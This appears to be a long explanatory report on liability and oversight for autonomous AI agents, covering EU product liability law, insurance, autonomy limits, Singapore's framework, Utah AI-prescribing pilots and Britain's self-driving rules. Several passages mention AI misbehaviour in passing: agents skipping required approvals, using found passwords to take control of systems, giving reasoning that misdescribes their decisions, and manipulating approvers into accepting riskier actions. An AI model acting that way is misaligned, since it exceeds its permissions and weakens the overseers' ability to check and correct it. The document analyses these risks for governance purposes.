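The EU has chosen liability without fault for defective products. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, covers software, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. It applies to products first marketed or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected in May.

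The directive's rules take effect through national laws. Countries may not make them stricter or looser unless the directive allows it, but a firm still needs to read the law of each country where it sells.

Suppose the valve accident had happened in Dublin in 2027, with an agent first sold that year. The patient's claim against the software firm would go roughly like this:

1. He presents enough facts to make his claim plausible. The court can then order the firm to disclose relevant evidence, in a form he can understand, while protecting its trade secrets.
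2. He has to prove that the agent was defective, meaning less safe than people have a right to expect or than the law requires. The court considers how people could be expected to use the agent, what other products it would connect to, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after its release.
3. The court presumes a defect if the firm withholds evidence, if the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
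4. Once he has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused his injury if the injury is typical of such a defect.
5. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, he needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court must presume it.

The firm can try to rebut any of these presumptions. The directive's rule on obvious malfunctions resembles Ramakrishnan's doctrine, under which the firm could win by proving that it tested carefully. But the directive would require the firm to show that the agent was safe enough or that something else caused the injury.

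This liability does not cover everything an agent does. People have no right to expect a perfect product, so a court might decide that an agent which makes a harmless mistake once in 50,000 jobs is not defective. An agent that uses a stranger's password to take control of a building's water is much more likely to count as defective.

The European Union's directive does not exempt a firm from liability merely because its product did something unexpected. The closest exemption covers defects that nobody could have discovered given existing scientific and technical knowledge. Izquierdo Grau, in *Development risks defence in the digital age*, calls this defence one of the pillars of product liability law.

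The test is whether anyone could have discovered the defect, so a firm cannot rely on its own ignorance. A tester who gave the repairs agent a mailbox full of passwords could probably have discovered that it would use them. The household robot that injured an infant for no known reason is a harder case. Perhaps nobody could have found the defect if it is described as an obscure fault in the robot's vision system, but its makers could have tested for it if it is described as a failure to recognise people some of the time. As with foreseeability, a broader description makes liability harder to escape.

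The defence is also less useful for software than for most products. A firm that can still update its agent remains in control of it, and discoveries made while the firm has that control count against it. Manufacturers can usually avoid liability for defects that arose after the sale, but not when the cause is software under their control, including an update, or the lack of a safety update.

The patient could claim his whole loss from the software firm, or from the model's developer if the model was a defective component. The property manager's mistake would not reduce the compensation the software firm owed the patient, and no contract could limit his rights. Whoever paid him could then seek contributions from the other liable companies under national law. He would normally have three years to sue from when he knew, or should have known, about his injury, the defect and who was liable.

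However, the directive covers only individuals, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property not used solely for work or to data not used for work at all. If half the harm in the two-version example were lost business income, the firm would pay for only half of the harm and would again choose autonomy.

National law still governs those other losses. The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, as politicians renew their calls for legislation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that lawmakers disagree about bringing the rules back. One Green member dismissed the worry about innovation, saying, "If a phone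 charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative".

### What a claimant can prove

Under either rule, someone has to show what happened. Ramakrishnan thinks people exaggerate how hard this is with AI. Courts decide whether a driver was careless without studying the driver's brain. They can likewise judge an AI company by its policies, its decision to release a product and the product's accident rate, without knowing how the model works.

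This is a good answer to whether the company was careless. But the claimant must also prove that the carelessness caused the injury, and the details of the incident may matter for that.

The agent's logs are the best place to start. If the software firm kept them, they would show when the agent opened the old email, which password it entered, when it shut the valve and who had changed its permissions. They would not show why it did these things. The agent's written reasoning may suggest a cause, but it can misdescribe how the agent reached its decision, so an investigator should treat it as a lead to check.

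One way to check it is to rerun the job on a copy of the system, changing one thing at a time. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent shuts the valve in 30 of 100 repeats. It does so in three of 100 with a newer model trained to ask first, and in none with either the software firm's new block on stored passwords or the old email deleted. Each of the three companies could therefore have prevented most or all of these accidents. The experiment would not show which of them should have done so, but it would rule out any claim that one of these precautions would have made no difference. It would work only if the companies had kept the same model, settings and mailbox.

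The law can discourage developers from keeping evidence that victims would need to bring a claim. Ramakrishnan compares a developer that runs its model on its own servers, where it can log what users do, with one that publishes the model for anyone to download. Publishing the model is riskier, but it also makes claims harder to bring, because if a criminal uses the model in an attack, the victims may never be able to prove which model it was.

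Strict liability can give a developer even more reason to hide the causal link between its system and a harm, because the developer's care does not affect whether it is liable. Under negligence, a developer that chose the riskier method without good reason would at least risk being found careless. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages for developers that cause harm and fail to discover and disclose it.

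The EU's presumptions help with this, but a court can order a firm to disclose only the evidence it has, so a firm that never kept logs has nothing to hand over. The patient could still argue that proof was excessively difficult, but he would have to show that a defect was likely. A better rule would require the firm to keep specified logs and let the court presume a defect if they were missing.

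### Insurance and compensation funds

Insurance can restore the incentive that insolvency removes. If the firm had to insure against the full £4 million disaster before selling the autonomous version, a premium matching the risk would be £40,000 a year, plus the insurer's costs. The firm would keep no more than £80,000 and would choose supervision again. Compulsory motor insurance likewise ensures that a driver's victims don't depend on the driver's savings for compensation.

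This works only if the premium reflects how much the agent does alone. If the insurer charged the same for both versions, the firm would sell the autonomous one, because its choice would no longer affect its premium. The insurer could set premiums by permission, charging more for an agent that can log into other systems than for one that drafts bookings. It would need to estimate the residual risk of each.

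Insurance is also fairer than leaving the loss with one person. If the firm has 1,000 customers, it could cover a £40,000 premium by charging each £40 more a year. The people who benefit from the agent would then pay for the harm it does, including harm that was nobody's fault.

An insurance policy's wording matters as much as its price. A policy that excluded actions an AI system took without human approval would leave the firm uninsured for the accidents that strict liability is supposed to cover. Anyone relying on insurance when assigning responsibility in advance should therefore check the exclusions, the maximum payment, and whether an injured outsider can claim directly from the insurer.

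Some victims will still have nobody to claim from, because the responsible firm has gone bankrupt or has a valid defence. The European Union's directive lets member states use existing compensation schemes or set up new ones, preferably without public money. An industry levy could fund such a scheme. A flat levy would charge firms with dangerous agents no more than firms with safe ones, so the levy should rise with what an agent can do on its own. Where agents bring large benefits to the public, Herbosch's argument supports some contribution from taxpayers.

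### Blaming the agent

Companies may still try to avoid paying by arguing that the AI acted on its own. According to Ramakrishnan, California's AB 316 stops defendants in civil cases from using an AI's autonomy as a defence. The software firm could not escape liability there by saying that the agent had decided to shut the valve.

But removing one defence does not create strict liability. Outside product liability, the patient would still have to prove that the firm was careless, and the firm could reply that it had taken reasonable precautions. In the two-version example, AB 316 alone would not change the choice of a firm that was careful and could prove it.

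Some scholars would make AI agents legal persons, so that victims could sue the agent itself. Herbosch is doubtful, partly because an agent would still need a human to represent it in many situations. IMDA's group thought that an agent could not meaningfully be accountable for harm.

Personhood could also protect the firms behind the agent from liability. Suppose the software firm gave its agent £10,000 and the law allowed victims to claim only from the agent. The firm could then lose no more than £10,000 and would keep at least £110,000 from the autonomous version, so it would have a strong incentive to remove supervision. A legislature could prevent this by requiring each agent to carry enough insurance to compensate its victims, but the firm could buy that insurance itself without the agent being a person.

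## Setting limits on what the system may do alone

A company that has agreed to pay for harm that nobody listed in advance cannot prevent each unexpected event, because it doesn't know what those events will be. It can still restrict how much damage any of them could do by setting autonomy limits, which are restrictions, built into a system or its setting, on what the system may do without a person's approval.

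Suppose a hotel uses an AI agent to order food, linen and cleaning supplies. The agent reads the hotel's email, can buy from any website and pays from an account that holds £300,000. A manager reviews its orders every Friday.

### What each kind of limit contains

The hotel could restrict the agent in five ways. Each contains some surprises that nobody at the hotel has thought of, and misses others.

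| Limit | The hotel's version | Surprises it contains | Surprises it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted tools and data | The agent sees the stock list and 12 suppliers' ordering pages, but no email or guest records | Anything that needs a tool or information the agent lacks, such as paying a fake invoice sent by email | Misuse of what is left, such as ordering 4,000 towels |
| Caps on spending and time | A £20,000 budget, and no orders while the duty manager is away | Any error that grows with money or hours, whatever caused it | Harm that is cheap and quick |
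| Approval for irreversible acts | The manager approves orders that the hotel cannot cancel, apart from a small allowance for fresh food | Lasting mistakes that the manager can recognise from the request | Lasting effects of orders that looked easy to undo |
| Refusal outside stated conditions | The agent buys only items the hotel has bought before, in up to twice the usual quantity | Unfamiliar situations that the system can detect | Unfamiliar situations that look ordinary |
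| A safe state | The agent stops ordering, leaves the daily milk delivery running and telephones the manager | Further harm once something has triggered the stop | Harm already done |

Small differences in wording can decide whether a limit works. If the hotel allows the agent to spend £3,000 a day, it could spend £42,000 while the manager is away for a fortnight. With a £20,000 budget that only the manager can renew, the agent would have to stop at £20,000 until the manager approved more.

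Approval rules differ in who decides when the agent pauses. Safin and Balta distinguish a checkpoint, where the agent pauses at a fixed step every time, from an escalation, where the agent pauses because it judges that it should not continue alone. Escalation interrupts people less often. But an agent that is confidently wrong will not escalate, so the hotel needs checkpoints for the orders where a mistake would do the most harm.

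Limits handle unforeseen situations best when they list what the system may do and have it refuse everything else. The Utah Department of Commerce describes a pilot in which Legion Health's AI renews psychiatric prescriptions. The AI may only renew medicines the patient already takes and may not change a dose, a rule that applies even in situations its drafters never imagined. The AI must also pass the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. This list of warning signs covers only dangers that somebody foresaw. Patients can also ask for a human review, which helps when they notice a problem the list omits.

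A safe state needs a trigger that does not depend on knowing what has gone wrong. For example, the hotel could stop the agent whenever it spends twice the normal amount in a day.

Agents have sometimes acted without a person's approval when the rules required it, so a limit is more reliable when something other than the model enforces it. If the hotel gives the agent a prepaid card with £20,000 on it, the agent can't spend more, whereas a written instruction to spend no more than £20,000 works only if the agent obeys it.

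### How a limit changes who is responsible

Suppose the 12 suppliers let the hotel cancel orders within ten days for a 10% fee, except orders for fresh food. The hotel lets the agent spend up to £3,000 of its budget on fresh food without approval.

| Limits in place | Most the hotel could lose on bad orders before the Friday review |
|---|---|
| None | £300,000 |
| A £20,000 budget that only the manager can renew | £20,000 |
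| The same budget, with no more than £3,000 on orders the hotel cannot cancel | £4,700 |

The last figure is the £3,000 of food plus a 10% fee on the other £17,000. It holds only if the manager spots the bad orders within the ten days. After that, the maximum loss goes back to £20,000.

These limits are evidence that a company took care. Most of IMDA's working group thought that a company falls short of the legal standard if it has too few safeguards, particularly over what it controls. If the agent wasted £200,000, a court would want to know why the software company had built nothing to keep an agent that needed £20,000 from reaching £300,000. A prepaid card would have been a cheap precaution against a large loss. With one, the company could show that it had planned for errors it could not predict, though a court might still ask why it had not done more.

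A limit can also mark where one party's responsibility ends and another's begins. Say the hotel chose the £20,000 budget and the software company promised to enforce it. If the agent spends £26,000 on useless goods, the company should bear at least the £6,000 above the budget, because its control failed. Without a budget, the two would have to argue about the whole amount. Even with one, they may argue about the first £20,000, because the hotel accepted the risk of some bad purchases but perhaps not the risk that the agent would misread every quantity by a factor of ten.

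Finally, limits narrow the types of harm the system can cause. With open access to email and the web, the hotel's agent could expose guests' passport details or interfere with a stranger's website. If it can use only 12 ordering pages and a stock list, it can do little except waste money and buy the wrong things, and an insurer can price that risk. Because these harms are easier to foresee, the software company loses the excuse that it couldn't have expected them, but it also has far less to pay for.

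The £4,700 covers only the hotel's money. If the agent switches to a cheaper sauce that contains peanuts, a £6 order may put a guest in hospital. A spending cap doesn't address that risk, so the hotel needs a separate rule that a cook must approve any change of ingredient. Anyone who sets limits should calculate the maximum loss to outsiders separately from that to the user.

### Certifying an agent's autonomy

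A supplier's description of its own system's limits may be wrong, and customers can rarely check it. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue certificates of maximum autonomy. That body could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as the evaluator METR, or a company.

The developer would give the issuer a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a documented argument that the agent acts at, say, the approver level and no higher. The issuer would then run its own private tests. If the agent passed, the developer would store the certificate with the agent's technical details, where other developers and agents could read it. If the developer later changed the model, instructions, tools or environment, the certificate would be invalid until the developer repeated the process, though this could be quicker for a minor change.

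Feng and colleagues suggest first testing the agent on tasks without help. If it completes enough of them, it is at the highest autonomy level. If not, a person helps a little more in each round until it succeeds, and the amount of help determines the level. One problem is that this method partly measures competence. A reckless agent that never asks for help and gets most tasks wrong would fail the first round, so it might receive a lower autonomy rating than a careful agent that succeeds.

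Rare lapses are also hard to test for. By the rule of three, an issuer would need 30,000 tests without a lapse to be 95% confident that an agent skips a required approval less than once in 10,000 tasks. The certificate also indicates little about how much an agent can affect. The hotel's agent could hold the same certificate whether it had £20,000 or £300,000 to spend, as long as its tools had not changed.

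A certificate would still help assign responsibility, because it would record what the developer had promised on a given date. If the agent later acted above its certified level, the developer would have to explain why, or the hotel would if it had connected a new tool without telling anyone. An agent that reads email is harder to certify, because every message changes its environment slightly and the issuer would have to say which changes affect the certificate.

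### Singapore's framework

Singapore has put limits at the start of its official guidance. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, announced the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in Davos on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a statement from her ministry. IMDA wrote it for organisations that deploy agents. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists its four parts:

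1. Assess and bound the risks before deployment.
2. Make people meaningfully accountable.
3. Use technical controls and processes.
4. Enable end users to take responsibility.

The hotel should decide what the agent can access before it names the manager who will answer for the orders, because nobody can reasonably answer for an agent without knowing what it can access.

The fourth part treats users differently according to what they need. Conventus Law's *Singapore introduces new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* explains that some users mainly need to know that an agent is in use, what its limitations are and how to reach a person, while others mainly need training to use the agent well. A hotel guest who emails about an allergy and gets an agent's reply would presumably need that information, and the manager who sets the budget would need the training.

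IMDA updated the framework on 20 May. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the new version includes company case studies and covers third-party agents, multi-agent systems, and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Automation bias matters because the second part of the framework depends on people actually checking.

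The framework is guidance, so it does not determine who pays when an agent causes harm. It may still influence that decision, since a claimant could cite it as a description of what a careful company does.

### Loosening limits in stages

A company can start with tight limits and relax them as evidence accumulates. Utah is trying this with an AI that prescribes acne treatments. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the service, from the company Nolla Health, starts at $4.99 a month and has three stages of physician review. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives the details:

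| Stage | Who is covered | What the physician does |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100 patients | Approves every prescription before the patient receives it |
| Second | 500 patients | Reviews the AI's prescriptions afterwards, every day |
| Third | Later patients | Reviews a sample every week |

Some limits stay the same throughout the pilot. The AI treats only adults, does not treat severe acne and does not prescribe oral medication. It bases its choice of treatment on facial photographs and structured clinical data, and can choose only treatments approved in advance. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

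Because the AI can prescribe only from a short list, the worst prescription it can write is an unsuitable cream, however strangely it misreads a photograph. Daily review afterwards is also reasonable for a cream, because a physician can usually contact the patient before much harm is done. It would be a poor safeguard for an injection or a water valve. The list doesn't help if the AI mistakes something more serious for acne, since the harm would then come from its failure to refer the patient.

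The stages are too small to reveal rare problems. If a treatment recommendation were dangerous for one patient in 1,000, the first 100 patients would have a 90% chance of including no such case, and the next 500 would have a 61% chance. More common problems should show up. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. At that rate, physicians would disagree with fewer than 20 of the 500 prescriptions in the second stage, though disagreement does not always mean the patient was harmed.

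Weekly samples would catch fewer errors. If the AI writes 400 prescriptions in a week, four of them are wrong and the physician checks 20, the chance that the sample includes any of the four is about 19%. *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), from the consumer group Public Citizen, makes a related criticism of Utah's prescribing pilots, warning that human review becomes occasional instead of continuous. That is a fair description of the third stage. Whether it is a good objection depends on the results of the first two stages and on whether the company has to go back a stage when a sample contains an error.

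Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the company gets relief from certain state rules only for the service it proposed, and the state does not endorse that service. Patients and third parties who suffer physical harm can still use any legal remedy that the agreement does not waive. The company therefore carries most of the risk of unforeseen events, while the state, which made the experiment possible, does not expressly accept any. Porter, who holds approving bodies responsible along with users and developers, would probably hold the state responsible too.

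Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. It is unclear whether the AI counts as a medical device that needed federal approval.

In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Michelle Mello of Stanford warns that approval in stages carries a danger, because people approve one use of AI and soon have far more of it than they originally had in mind. Evidence that an AI prescribes acne cream safely shows little about how well it would prescribe anything else, so each new use should start again at the first stage.

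### Approvals and overseers that do not work

A person who must approve too many actions cannot review each one meaningfully. Suppose the hotel, to be safe, makes the manager approve every order. If the agent places 120 orders a day and she has half an hour to review them, she can spend 15 seconds on each. If one order in 600 is harmful, she will see about one a week among hundreds that are fine, and she will probably start approving without reading. If the hotel asks her only about the four orders a day that it cannot cancel, she has more than seven minutes for each.

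IMDA's group recognised this problem. It thought that meaningful human involvement gets harder as agents become faster and their work more complex. It suggested that companies monitor routine, low-risk tasks and require human authorisation only for significant decisions. Feng and colleagues add that an agent with its own aims might exploit an inattentive approver by gradually persuading them to accept riskier actions.

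Human overseers can be blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". In her comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

This could happen in another Utah pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions. According to Drug Topics (2026), the AI will decide alone in later phases, but the company will still list one of its physicians as the prescriber. Doctronic has acknowledged that both it and its physicians are liable for any problems. The company's acceptance of liability is good for patients, and Stanford Law School reports that Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI. The physicians are in a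 harder position, because an error in a prescription that a physician never saw could damage her reputation even if insurance pays the patient.

A simple test is whether the named person could have stopped the action and had enough time and information to know they should. If not, the company can still make them the contact for victims, but it should not present them as the person who decided.

**Limits that users can switch off.** Anthropic's data showed that many experienced users of coding agents turn approvals off. The hotel manager could, with two clicks, remove both the budget and the £3,000 limit on orders that the hotel cannot cancel. The maximum loss would then rise from £4,700 to £300,000. The software company should show her these two figures before she confirms, and keep a record of what she saw, because she would learn almost nothing from a warning such as "this may increase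 risk".

But the supplier should not let her switch off every limit. A budget protects the hotel's own money, which the hotel is entitled to risk, while the rule about ingredients protects guests, who have no say in the agent's settings. The supplier should keep control of limits that protect outsiders, or at least make the hotel give a reason for removing them.

Suppliers can adopt limits to shift liability to their customers. In the story about Alice's personal assistant, Company Y's terms of use told customers not to use the assistant for illegal activities. This restricted Alice, who had asked for a place in a class, but did nothing to stop the assistant from breaking into a server. Suppliers can use approvals in the same way. If the software company makes the manager click "confirm" on 120 orders a day, it can say afterwards that she approved whichever one went wrong.

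If the supplier could remove a limit without letting the agent do anything new, and only who pays would change, the limit is a contract term and should not count as a safety measure.

### Whether some autonomy is beyond assignment

All this assumes that someone can be held responsible for the agent once the limits are right. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) argues that no assignment of responsibility can be legitimate above a certain level of autonomy, and criticizes frameworks such as Singapore's for assuming that a legitimate assignment is always possible.

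Their theorem concerns groups in which people and AI agents influence one another in a loop. At the hotel, the agent proposes orders, the manager reacts and the agent adjusts its next proposals. Two quantities describe each AI agent in the loop. Executive autonomy is the probability that the agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve. Epistemic autonomy is the share of the information in its beliefs that the supervisor does not have. Λ is the lowest product of these two quantities among the AI agents in the loop.

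A legitimate assignment must meet four requirements:

- **Attributability:** people or agents bear responsibility only for outcomes that their actions affect.
- **Foreseeability:** nobody's share is greater than the probability with which they could foresee the outcome.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one of them has more than a trivial share.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 100%.

The theorem also assumes that each AI agent's behaviour is a mixture of what a human would choose and a policy of its own, that a participant can foresee an outcome if and only if they can affect it, and that every loop settles into a single stable state.

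The proof for a loop with *n* members then goes like this:

1. Some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop, so only they can be responsible for them.
2. Because part of each AI agent's thinking is hidden from the others, no member can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ.
3. By the foreseeability requirement, their shares add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ).
4. The shares must add up to 1, which is impossible if Λ is greater than 1 − 1/*n*.

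With three members, the threshold is two-thirds. If Λ is 0.7, each member can bear at most 30% of the responsibility, so at least 10% is left over. In an invented example with eight trading agents and ten people, Λ is 0.621, just under the threshold. If people review an AI's output and nothing flows back to it, the theorem doesn't apply, however autonomous the AI is, because there is no loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga also ran 3,000 simulated systems, which matched the formula, but they acknowledge that this tests only the model's consistency, not whether it describes real systems.

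The second step has a gap. How well someone can foresee an outcome depends both on what they know about the agent and on how common the outcome is. If an outcome happens 95% of the time, everyone in the loop can foresee it with 95% probability, even if Λ is 0.7 and the agent's thinking is mostly hidden. The paper's appendix includes a term for how common the outcome is, but the main proof leaves it out, so the threshold does not follow from the assumptions.

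The foreseeability requirement causes a bigger problem. If a driver runs a red light when there is a 2% chance of hitting somebody, and hits a cyclist, the driver could bear at most 2% of the responsibility under this requirement. In law, a defendant who should have foreseen the harm can owe the whole loss. If foresight capped each person's share, responsibility for most rare accidents would be impossible to assign, with or without AI. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid that result below their threshold only by assuming that the participants' chances of foreseeing the outcome add up to at least 100%.

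The model also differs from the law in who can be responsible, because it lets AI agents hold shares of responsibility even though nobody can sue them. In a hospital example, Tibebu and Shemtaga judge a loop of one physician and two AI agents to be safely below the threshold, with Λ at 0.175. But the physician can then bear at most 82.5% of the responsibility for some outcomes, and the rest must go to the AI agents. The model's first step also excludes everyone outside the loop, including the developer who trained the agents and could have trained them differently.

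So the theorem supports, at most, the claim that shares of responsibility tied to what each participant could foresee will not always add up to the whole. It does not show that no assignment works beyond some level of autonomy. According to Tibebu and Shemtaga, an organisation can reduce the agent's autonomy, leave some responsibility unassigned, or stop tying responsibility to individual causation and foresight. A company that accepts strict liability has deliberately taken the third option, and its promise to pay holds at any value of Λ, as long as it has the money. Naming an overseer who cannot affect the outcome also takes the third option, but it produces a moral crumple zone.

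Tibebu and Shemtaga's attention to feedback loops is useful because an agent that sees which requests its approver accepts, and adjusts later ones to match, may get better at winning approval without getting better at ordering. They suggest that organisations prevent AI agents from adapting to reviewers' responses within the same round of decisions. The hotel could do this by having the agent submit its non-cancellable orders in one batch each morning, with no chance to reword those the manager rejects.

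## How vehicle and financial rules name a responsible party in advance

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* settles who is responsible for a self-driving vehicle before it goes on the road. The government decides where the vehicle may drive itself, a registered company answers for how it drives, and the person in the driving seat commits no offence if it drives badly. A 2018 Act requires the vehicle's insurer to pay people injured by the vehicle. Financial regulation makes a named manager responsible for each part of a firm's business. Neither scheme requires anyone to have predicted the specific thing that went wrong.

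### The self-driving test

A vehicle passes the self-driving test if its makers intend it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously if equipment controls its motion and nobody is watching it or its surroundings in order to step in immediately. A car that steers itself but needs its driver to keep watching the road therefore fails the test.

To pass the test, a vehicle must be acceptably safe and have an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. The transport secretary must publish principles for judging safety. These must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for safer roads overall. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the first version before the secretary can authorise any vehicle. Politicians who answer to the public therefore accept the remaining risk, whereas with the repairs agent, a software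 firm accepted it on behalf of neighbours who had never heard of the product.

A car might pass the test on dry motorways and fail it in city centres, so each authorisation has to state:

- which feature of the vehicle does the driving
- whether someone must be in a position to take over
- how to switch the feature on and off
- the places and circumstances in which the vehicle passes the test

The last item gives an operational design domain legal force. If a vehicle has several such features, it must also be possible to tell which one was on at any moment. An investigator can then use the record of when a feature was switched on or off to find out who was responsible at, say, 8.14 pm, without judging how closely anyone was supervising.

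### The company that answers for the driving

Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity" at all times, and a public register shows who it is. The government must set requirements aimed at ensuring that this entity is reputable, financially sound and competent. The entity's general responsibility is to make sure that the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test after authorisation.

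The Act does not specify whether the carmaker or the software developer should take this role. They must settle that between themselves before the vehicle can go on the road, so the regulator knows which firm to approach without having to work out afterwards how much each contributed.

On journeys where nobody aboard can take over, a licensed operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. If an empty taxi stops across a tram line, the self-driving entity is responsible for its stopping there, and the operator is responsible for noticing and getting it moved.

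The government can impose civil sanctions when a vehicle commits a "traffic infraction", an act that would be an offence, or lead to a penalty charge, if a person were driving. It can fine the self-driving entity, order it to prevent a repetition, or order it to make amends to other road users. The entity does not face these sanctions if the operator's failure to meet its own requirements wholly caused the infraction. If the vehicle partly caused the infraction, both the entity and the operator can face sanctions.

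The criminal penalties are mainly for giving the government false safety information or failing to provide required information. A company that does either commits an offence unless it proves that it took all reasonable precautions. A person convicted of such an offence can be imprisoned for up to five years, or up to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone.

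The government can also require the company to nominate a person, with that person's consent, to be responsible for this information. If the company commits an information offence, the nominated person commits it too, unless they took all reasonable precautions. Champagne and Tonkens wanted a commander to consent to punishment for whatever a weapon did, but the nominated person accepts punishment only when the company fails to be candid, which they have some power to prevent.

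A company cannot be guilty of withholding information it never had, so these offences alone would give companies a reason not to collect it. The Act therefore lets the government require companies to collect information as well as share it.

### The person in the driving seat

If Priya sits behind the wheel while her car drives itself along a motorway, the Act calls her the "user-in-charge". She commits no offence if the car speeds or cuts across another vehicle, because the Act gives her immunity for anything that arises from the way the car is driven.

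She still has to be qualified and fit to drive, and she remains responsible for matters such as insurance and seat belts for children. She may also commit an offence if she switches the system on when the car is obviously in a dangerous state. Her immunity does not apply if:

- the car has asked her to take over and her time to do so has run out
- the offence concerns where the car has stopped, and she chose to leave it there
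- the car has used a toll road or charging zone and nobody has paid
- she has tampered with the car so that it drives itself outside its authorised conditions, or knows that someone else has

The rules on taking over are the most carefully designed part of the scheme. When the car reaches fog that it cannot handle, it may issue a "transition demand" for Priya to take control. She must be able to perceive the demand, and the rules have to take account of users with disabilities. She must have enough time to prepare and take over, and the car must keep driving safely in the meantime. The car must alert her again when the time runs out, and deal safely with the situation if she still does nothing.

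If Priya ignores the demand, she becomes liable like any other driver once the time to respond has passed. But she is not liable if the car then breaches its safety requirements by stopping dead in the outside lane, so the company cannot transfer responsibility for everything that follows by sounding an alarm. If she does take control, and the car has left her heading for a barrier with two seconds to react, she is liable only if her driving falls below the standard of a careful and competent driver.

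This does much to prevent the moral crumple zone that Elish described. One weakness is that Priya has to prove that she was the user-in-charge and that her time to take over had not run out. The best evidence is likely to be in the car's records, which the company may hold.

### Which parts are in force

Most of this scheme does not operate yet. Only general provisions took effect when the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* became law on 20 May 2024, and the government has been bringing in the rest by regulations. Since 1 January 2026, the existing offences of tampering with vehicles and fitting unsuitable parts have covered software, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*. Most of the rules on permits for self-driving passenger services followed on 15 May, but Digital Policy Alert notes that the civil sanctions for breaking them were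 not included.

Restrictions on marketing vehicles as self-driving will begin on 7 January 2027, as Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports. The government aims to implement the full Act in 2027, according to its *Automated Vehicles Act Implementation Programme*. Until the authorisation rules take effect, nobody can rely on the immunity described above.

The insurer's duty to pay is older, having been in force since 21 April 2021 under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*. It applies only to vehicles the government has recognised as able to drive themselves.

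### A crossing nobody expected

Danks and Kirby imagined a taxi hitting a pedestrian at a crossing with unusual markings. Suppose something similar happens once the British scheme is fully in force. For a festival, a council lets artists paint a zebra crossing with blue and orange waves. Priya's car, which is authorised to drive itself on that street, classifies the paint as a decorated road surface. It does not slow down and hits a pedestrian, breaking their leg. The car detected no problem, so it did not prompt Priya to take over, and nobody at the self-driving entity had imagined a crossing painted like that.

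| Party | Position after the accident | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Claims from the car's insurer without proving carelessness or a defect | He receives less if he partly caused the accident |
| Insurer | Pays him, then can claim from anyone else who is liable | It bears the loss itself if nobody else is liable |
| Self-driving entity | Faces civil sanctions if the car committed an infraction | A careful human might have driven in the same way |
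| Priya | Immune from prosecution for how the car drove | She had ignored a demand to take over, or tampered with the car |
| Licensed operator | Not involved, because Priya could take control | In an empty taxi, it would answer for detecting and responding to problems |
| Inspector | Investigates what caused the accident | Nothing: an inspector may never decide blame or liability |

The pedestrian claims under Part 1 of the 2018 Act, which makes the insurer liable for damage from an accident that an insured vehicle causes while driving itself, whether or not anyone should have foreseen the blue paint. If his losses are £80,000 and he was 25% responsible because he stepped out while reading his phone, he receives £60,000.

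The insurer can then try to recover this money from anyone liable under ordinary negligence or product liability law, as HSF Kramer's *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act* (2018) explains. The difficult questions about foreseeability and undiscoverable defects return at this stage, but the pedestrian already has his money, and the dispute is between companies that can afford lawyers and experts. If the insurer loses, it can spread the cost across its customers' premiums.

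The company's sanction depends on whether the car committed an infraction, which in turn depends on whether a person driving the same way would have committed an offence. The Act assumes that nothing can be proved about that imaginary driver's state of mind. Many driving offences depend on what the driver did, so the company gains little by arguing that its software had no harmful intent and that nobody expected the paint. It can argue that the painted waves hid the crossing so well that a careful human would also have driven on. If the government accepts this, there may be no infraction, but the insurer still has to pay.

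If there was an infraction, the government could fine the company or order it to make its cars slow down whenever people are waiting beside unfamiliar markings. It could also make the company compensate inconvenienced other road users, such as drivers who waited three hours for the street to reopen. An infraction is also a ground for suspending or changing the vehicle's authorisation, so the government could stop the cars driving themselves near painted crossings until the company has corrected the problem.

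Inspectors investigate to reduce future risk. They can demand records and ask the police to let them interview a witness first. An inspector's report could state that the company had never tested its cars on coloured crossings, even if readers infer carelessness, but it could not give an opinion that the company was to blame. The government has to arrange a separate inquiry into whether to use its enforcement powers. This separation should make engineers more willing to explain what went wrong, though they will still worry about how others use their answers. Regulations will determine whether courts can admit the reports as evidence.

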